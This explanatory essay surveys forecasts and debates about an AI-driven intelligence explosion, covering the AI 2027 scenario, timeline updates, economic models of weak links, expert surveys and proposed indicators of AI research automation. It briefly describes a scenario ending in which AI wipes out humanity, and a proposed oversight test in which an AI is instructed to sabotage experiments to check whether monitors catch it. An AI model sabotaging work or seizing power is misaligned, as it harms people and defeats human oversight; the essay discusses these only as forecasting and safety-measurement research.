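AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, presents this sequence as a story. AI learns to write code without human help in 2027 and takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows later that year. The largest physical changes come afterwards. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity to make room for its own infrastructure, and in another, people begin to colonise space around 2030.

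The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his single most likely year, and other team members had later medians.

The group's forecasts now use milestones that follow the same sequence. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. These milestones describe what AI can do, so even the last could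 arrive while most offices still used older technology.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. By April the forecasts were moving earlier again (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo had concluded that the length of coding task AI could manage was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder needs, from an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

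*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added forecasting methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the forecast dates barely changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) moved the dates much earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Astral Codex Ten |
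| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 | The Independent |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50 per cent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027 (all the authors) | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

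The group has also graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, and found that progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objects that this figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17 per cent of the prediction, while AI companies' revenue had reached 80 per cent. The AI 2027 side has replied that revenue has since overtaken the prediction. These grades fitted poorly with the view that research is automated first, because the research speed-up was far behind the prediction while revenue was roughly on schedule.

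By November, however, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone would then account for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. Their simplest extrapolations now give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7-fold figure, the median date is February 2027.

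These methods are less independent than they look, since several use evidence from the same company and the fastest depends directly on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warn that their work may contain errors, and assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The report was the biggest reason they changed their minds, and Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A change this large suggests that the earlier date did not have much evidence behind it either.

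Davidson's model and a related one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra show how one wrong input can spoil an otherwise careful forecast. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both were close on spending and chip prices but assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was 200 per cent.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano now expects much faster progress within a year or two, partly because he expects AI to automate AI research the way it has already automated much of mathematics. According to a summary by Patel quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast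 With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down. In 2018, he expected AI to transform the economy for years before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

### The argument from mathematics

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, makes this comparison in detail. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

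The speed of progress in mathematics partly changed his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* explains that this is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward, and that people had solved only one of the others. Mint reports the solution as OpenAI's claim, whereas Patel treats it as established.

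Ord objects to reading too much into such results. He accepts, in an essay on mathematics that Patel quotes, that AI is starting to automate proof, but he finds "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Many mathematicians would agree that proof is only part of their subject. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them, and even those who thought AI might one day surpass people at every mathematical task denied that mathematics would then be "solved". Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, made a similar point in an October lecture that The Indian Express covers in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, calling problem-solving a means to broader ends. The corresponding worry about AI research is that a machine could run any experiment it was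 given but be unable to identify the ones worth running.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so a great deal must be possible without that ability. He argues that the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new ideas, whereas AI companies can use a method that trains better models before anyone understands why it works. Deep learning, the approach behind modern AI, has needed little new theory in a decade and a half. On this view, a machine that tries thousands of ideas would be far more valuable to an AI company than to mathematics.

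His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already seen the value of attention, a technique that lets a model connect distant parts of a text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI good at combining known ideas might have done so.

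AI research also has an advantage over the deeper parts of mathematics because its results can be checked sooner. Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, with the maker of a popular series of mathematics videos, discusses how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. A new training method is tested in a training run. At most companies, the largest runs take months, but a small test takes much less time.

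This reply to Ord is persuasive about what AI companies want, but it may understate the resources needed to check whether an idea works. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language without building anything, but a training method may have to be tried on a very large model before anyone knows whether it works. Patel's own example, the transformer, illustrates the problem. Chan and colleagues report that the transformer brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small ones when it uses little. An AI testing ideas in small experiments in 2015 might therefore have invented the transformer and discarded it. Patel's argument works best where small tests predict the results of large ones, and for making existing code run faster, where the result is easy to measure.

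### The case from GovAI

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, covers these limits more fully. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They have inside knowledge of their companies' work, but those companies also benefit when people believe their products will soon be extraordinarily powerful.

The paper claims that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, but people still do much of the design work, so each improvement speeds up only part of it. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share. If AI research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold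 in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The growing difficulty of research and limits on compute and data could all weaken this loop. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Others, such as training runs, take time no matter how clever the researchers are.

Chan and colleagues have the most evidence on the growing difficulty of research. They use a number called the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Fully automated research accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The paper uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

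Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of those estimates that each doubling in the quality of AI software would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the first nine would take about 17 months in total, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

That result depends on full automation, no shortage of compute or data, and returns that stay high throughout. The estimates of those returns are also very uncertain, and the result is sensitive to them. In two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1, in one case as low as 0.38. The estimates come from a period when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true returns could be higher.

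The evidence on compute is limited and mixed. It suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do. Training data could also run short, since after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI systems may avoid that limit in AI research by learning from their own experiments, but this may not work in biology and other fields, which is another reason to think AI research could pull ahead.

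Chan and colleagues have only indirect support for their argument about tasks that resist automation. It comes from a theoretical paper in which AI automates both software and hardware research. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress. Companies might avoid some long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model, but the limits of this approach are unclear.

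The paper describes a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion but does not predict one. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed, though newer systems are probably getting close. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper have AI automating AI research projects of several months by mid-2028, if the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months. AI companies hold much of the missing evidence, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it.

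## The view that growth stays gradual

People who expect growth to stay gradual agree with the other two camps that AI gets better every year, that companies and households use it widely, and that it may become one of the most valuable technologies ever built. But they see what others call the build-up as ordinary progress and doubt that an explosion will follow. They argue that each improvement in AI takes more resources than the last, and that each new use has to wait for products, habits and laws to change.

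Gradual progress can still be very fast. In the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith points out that nobody counts even AI's recent leap in mathematics as an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress only continues at its present rate.

### AI as normal technology

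Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University named one version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay on their blog AI Snake Oil. They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should stay in control of it, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

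They distinguish four activities, each of which depends on the one before. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or company to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new kinds of organisation, new norms and new laws.

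Developers also depend on users, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, because they learn from use what they need to fix. When that post appeared, Waymo's self-driving cars had been in development for about 20 years and still did not carry passengers on freeways or in snow. Each stage needed careful trials on real roads. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero took three hours to learn to play chess better than any human, entirely by playing against itself. If most AI has to develop the way Waymo did, laboratories cannot get far ahead of the people who use their products.

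Narayanan and Kapoor have the most evidence for fields where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do or experience, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

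In other fields, organisations are often the slowest to change. Narayanan developed this point in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric power but kept the gears and belts, and this did not work well. They took 40 years to learn to send power wherever they needed it and to rearrange the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan calls this stage adaptation. He expects it to take decades for AI too, and says it has not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

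He adds that AI has become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks is useful, because a company can give it just those tasks. An agent that fails at random three times in ten gets the same benchmark score, but somebody has to check everything it does.

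The view does not depend on models improving slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed many people, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone persuaded by that disappointment may have misunderstood the essay.

These arguments make a good case that the economy will change slowly, but they apply less inside an AI company, where developers use and test new models themselves. AI research is therefore closer to AlphaZero than to Waymo. The 2025 essay rejects a fast takeoff outright. In the keynote, Narayanan says more cautiously that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

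Narayanan still doubts that recursive self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence. A company that says its AI built its own successor might only mean that a model proposed many small changes, tested them and kept the ones that worked. Researchers have long automated that kind of search. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute ideas to AI would be a far bigger achievement. He expects AI to make the most progress on qualities that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and sees no clear way even to test for creativity. He also notes that a superintelligence looking for a cancer treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

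Clinical trials would delay the benefits of an explosion but would not prevent one. Narayanan's concession about efficiency may matter more than he suggests, because more efficient models let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Large gains in efficiency could therefore speed up research before AI showed much creativity. His argument rules out an explosion only if such gains end early.

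### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Making almost anything involves many tasks, and those that do not improve hold back the rest. In the published version of his essay on AI and the economy, he observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though a computer can do them almost instantly.

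Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI cannot speed up 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, that work takes 9 hours and the whole job takes 19, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the job would still take 10 hours, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

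| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

As long as AI can't do half of a job, making AI faster achieves very little. Most of the gain comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Jones (2026) therefore says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed "the vast majority of the weak links".

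Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to American economic history. They calculate that machines have improved at any given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They estimate that around half of past growth came from automation (summarised in Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

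Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, though they warn that their numbers are preliminary. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", is named after the rapid improvement of computer chips. Growth in that scenario reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate output would double in a little under six years, still slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's "slow" takeoff.

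In these simulations, weak links only delay an explosion, and Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. Weak links would prevent an explosion permanently only if some essential task could never be automated.

Critics reply that the remaining tasks may not limit growth for long. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Companies can also reorganise a job to need less of whatever AI cannot do. In the example, the 10 hours that AI cannot speed up might be a manager's time for checking every page. Checking only one page in five would cut that to 2 hours and raise the maximum speed-up from AI from tenfold to fiftyfold.

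The history of electric factories shows that reorganising works but can take 40 years. Weak links can grow in the meantime. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of software engineering before AI. Deciding what to build, and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it, arguably take more work now that AI produces so much code. The critics are probably right about the direction of change, but neither side has good evidence about how fast companies will reorganise around AI.

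Weak links would also have to make up quite a large share of AI research to prevent an explosion there. If a tenth of the research could not be sped up, speeding up the rest could still make the whole up to ten times as fast. If progress also sped up tenfold, two years of it would take less than two and a half months, which arguably already counts as years of progress in months. A tenfold limit would rule out an explosion only in the strict sense of infinitely fast progress. But if half of the research could not be sped up, progress could at most double in speed.

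### What forecasters expect

Many experts outside the AI companies expect slower progress than the companies' leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

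The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

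The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by their 50 per cent for 2050 gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. This is only a rough guide, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

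These forecasts are evidence for a delay, but only weak evidence on whether an explosion will happen. An AI system could automate AI research and still not meet this definition if it could not do the work of lawyers, accountants and every other office profession. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may also expect an explosion in 2051.

The panel's views on AI's impact by 2040 bear more directly on the dispute. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They gave another 35 per cent to a bigger impact, with 24 per cent for a technology on the scale of agriculture and 11 per cent for one on the scale of the rise of humans.

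Judging by the institute's records, these forecasters tend to underestimate AI. In April the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

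A third case comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the panel's earlier results. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim holds up, AI did so in the first year or so of a roughly 15-year period. All three cases concern tests and mathematical problems, so they are a good reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive ahead of the panel's dates, but a weaker reason to expect the same of its economic effects.

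### Naam and the missing explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer known for predicting the fall in the price of solar power, makes the most direct case against an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop of AI improving AI is itself too weak to cause one, whereas Narayanan and Jones mostly discuss what happens outside the laboratory. He mentions the forecasters' record and admits that he could be the next to underestimate AI.

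Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects "incredibly rapid" progress compared with nearly any other technology. But in September he saw no sign in the available data that progress was speeding up, and he argued that just maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

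The loop gain measures how much of an improvement comes back after one trip around the loop. With a gain of 1 or more, the loop sustains itself. If Naam's figure refers to this gain, it is between 0.1 and 0.2 today. At 0.2, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would help researchers find another 2 per cent, which would help them find another 0.4 per cent, and so on. The total would level off at 12.5 per cent unless something outside the loop, such as more chips, added to it.

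Naam's October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, summarises his evidence. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than benchmarks had led people to expect. The company's AI use per researcher, measured in tokens, rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Anthropic reports that better AI has been key to maintaining its current pace, so some of AI's help may be going into keeping progress from slowing down.

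The large gap between 124 and 1.6 is hard to interpret. Experiments need chips, so a shortage of chips would limit their number however good the AI was. Researchers may also use the extra tokens to design better experiments, which would not show up in a count of experiments. Naam himself calls the figure of 5 to 10 a "tentative calibration".

The follow-up also challenges the idea that millions of AI researchers could make up for a weak loop. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the amount of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents helps to solve many problems quickly but helps much less with harder ones. The returns look logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same fixed gain. OpenAI's mathematics result, which used around 10,000 agents, is a possible counterexample, but Naam replies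 that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed.

If returns are this poor, there would be no explosion even if AI did all the research. An older post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, makes the point mathematically. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as *T* log *T*, where *T* is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. According to the post, it is plausible that designing machines works this way, but nobody knows for sure.

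Naam therefore argues against an explosion on present evidence, but he says that this conclusion should change with the data and that breakthroughs could make the loop self-sustaining. The loop might also strengthen without a breakthrough, because AI is doing a growing share of the research.

The main arguments in this section all predate METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Jones and Tonetti dated their draft March, the institute's survey closed in May, and Narayanan gave his keynote in July. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, contradicts Naam's September claim most directly.

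Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration, which becomes clear once unreleased models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

Naam replied later in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up but says that much of the speed-up came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though he adds that their analysis does not settle how much of it came from AI. He calls Anthropic irresponsible for making METR redact the most compelling evidence, and he argues that AI is far less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest.

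According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), others with similar doubts included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who work for Anthropic's competitors but were speaking for themselves. The sceptics' objections included the redactions and the even faster growth in Anthropic's spending on compute.

The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Higher spending could still explain it, because Anthropic could have spent more on experiments, staff or data. Even if METR is right about AI's share, progress that doubles in speed once may not keep accelerating. But an effect that large would be hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as the one Naam described in September.

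## The indicators that have been proposed

By the time METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, several research groups had proposed ways to track the build-up. Four questions help to compare their proposals.

- Does the indicator move early? A leading indicator moves before AI research speeds up, while there is still time to prepare. A lagging one moves afterwards.
- Does it tell the rival views apart? A number that would rise whether the economy changes first, AI research speeds up first or growth stays gradual can't show which view is right.
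- Can anyone game it? A company could train a model on a test's questions, publish only its best results or choose a flattering definition.
- Can outsiders see it, or do they have to take a company's word for it?

No proposed indicator does well on all four criteria. Anyone can test a released model, and the results can give early warning, but they reveal little about how companies use their models. Company records are more informative on this, but most are secret.

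### CSET's three groups

Toner and colleagues sort the indicators from CSET's workshop into broad capabilities, benchmarks of AI research skill, and signs inside AI companies.

One proposed set of indicators covers three broad capabilities that AI probably needs before it can do most AI research. It has to complete tasks that take people months, which METR's time horizon tracks. It has to cope with "messy" tasks, where the instructions are vague, other people are involved and success is hard to measure. It also has to pick up facts and skills as it works. In January 2026 there were few good measures of the last two. All three could give early warning, because a model must have an ability before anyone can use it. But they would make AI more useful in ordinary offices as well as laboratories, so progress on them fits both the economy-first and research-first views.

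AI research skills can be ranked from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks for only the first two. A realistic test of research leadership would need a large codebase, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and models may already have trained on the public ones.

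AI could fully automate research only after mastering the top rungs, so the most important data might arrive shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. This would give some warning, but it would be based on only two or three data points.

Anthropic has since begun to measure something close to the upper rungs. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. This kind of test is useful, but outsiders can't repeat it on Anthropic's private research.

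Signs inside companies include how they divide their research spending, whom they hire, how large the tasks they give AI are, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Toner and colleagues consider two other signs, the pace of algorithmic progress and researchers' own impressions, especially valuable and relatively easy to collect. Signs inside companies reflect real use of AI, but they may lag. If progress accelerated quickly, AI could reduce researchers to a marginal role before hiring figures changed.

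Even good data might not settle the dispute. Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automation could develop:

- AI makes research 20 per cent more productive, then ten times, then a thousand times, as each improvement speeds up the next.
- AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- A few tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
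- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

At first, all four possibilities would look much the same, with AI taking over more of today's tasks and researchers reporting that it helps. A record of what human researchers do would be more informative. It would support the first possibility if people had less and less to do while progress sped up, and the last if new work kept replacing the tasks AI took over.

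Both sides can also explain away results that don't fit their views. In 2025 models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign that they lacked general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. Forecasters can limit this by saying in advance what would surprise them. The AI Futures Project published probabilities before METR's report, so readers could see how badly the result fitted its forecasts.

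### The economists' wish list

Cunningham and colleagues start from a mathematical model of the feedback loop, in which the loop gain is the product of three numbers: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from better AI, and the improvement in AI that comes from more efficient algorithms. They say that estimating this product and tracking it over time is arguably the most important empirical task in the debate, and they include a wish list of missing data they want from companies.

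One proposed indicator is growth in algorithmic efficiency. Dividing the logarithm of this growth by the logarithm of growth in research effort gives the return to research, provided that efficiency has been growing steadily. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for small-scale pretraining (the main early stage of training), to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, 1.5-fold growth in efficiency implies a return of about 0.4, threefold growth a return of 1, and tenfold growth a return of about 2.1. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, since many companies stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024. The economists therefore ask for the training compute of newer models.

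Another proposed indicator is how companies divide research spending among staff, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. A company that spends well will keep buying each input until another dollar brings the same gain on any of them, so each input's share of the budget shows how much research effort depends on it. If a fifth of the research budget goes on running AI researchers, a 1 per cent increase in that compute adds about 0.2 per cent to research effort.

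Nobody outside the companies has good data on this inference spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean an increase from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and the two would have very different implications.

Spending alone does not show whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion. Companies could test this by giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers instead, which would be cheaper, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected almost nothing from doubling researchers alone, that would support Erdil and Barnett's argument that a shortage of compute holds research back.

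The third major request is for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Toner and colleagues propose a similar measure, the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. Counting lines of code can be misleading, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people supplied every important idea.

Both versions require someone to decide what counts as an advance. If AI finds nine changes that each cut training compute by 1 per cent, and a person finds one that halves it, AI has produced 90 per cent of the advances but only about 12 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company that wanted to look highly automated could report the first figure, and one that feared regulation could report the second. Publishing the size of each gain would make such selective reporting harder.

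The wish list also covers the economic loop, in which useful AI earns money that pays for better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask for AI companies' revenue over time, evidence on whether better models make it cheaper for the companies to raise money, and data linking the use of AI on particular tasks to what firms produce. These measures would help show whether broad capabilities were improving as fast as narrow ones.

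### Measuring automation inside companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and discusses how feasible and how commercially sensitive each one is. Some of these researchers also wrote the GovAI paper on intelligence explosions, which came out six months later. Many of the changes these researchers would look for have other possible causes.

| Metric | Change that would suggest more automation | What else could explain it |
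|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | More goes to running AI inside the company, relative to serving customers | Demand from customers or investors |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste |
| Number of researchers | The number falls | Less funding or a new strategy |
| Researchers' time | More goes to directing and checking AI | Changed company priorities |
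| Training compute needed for a fixed score | It falls faster | Better data or larger training runs |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Managers write down permissions that staff already gave informally |

Headcount is especially hard to interpret. AI that assists researchers can make each one more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks that still need people.

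The metrics therefore work best together. Chan and colleagues would worry if companies used AI more in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, while the number of defects in AI's work was rising. They also propose measuring how well people oversee the research. For example, a company could instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and count how often the company's monitoring systems detected it. A poor result would show that automated research was dangerous, but would be of little use in predicting how soon an explosion might come.

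Most of the metrics are lagging indicators, and small changes in them can matter a great deal. AI might do nearly all the research, but progress might stay slow because people still set the direction. If AI then learned to set the direction too, progress could accelerate sharply while the metrics barely changed. By the weak-link formula, raising the share of work that AI can do instantly from 95 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from twentyfold to a hundredfold.

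Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and their incentives conflict. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Toner and colleagues point out that companies may also release information selectively to attract investors. Third parties can estimate some figures, such as headcount and the broad division of compute, from public sources. For more sensitive data, the March paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry.

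The September paper by Chan and colleagues reduces the list to four subjects that governments should require companies to report: how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, how research spending is allocated, and how AI is used in high-stakes research decisions. It also suggests placing auditors inside the companies, which would help reduce secrecy and gaming, though the auditors would still need agreed definitions.

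Outsiders are still far from having such data. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) offer a taxonomy of activity that could contribute to recursive self-improvement. They find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

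They also find no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI has automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated. The last is close to AI's share of technical advances, which the economists asked for.

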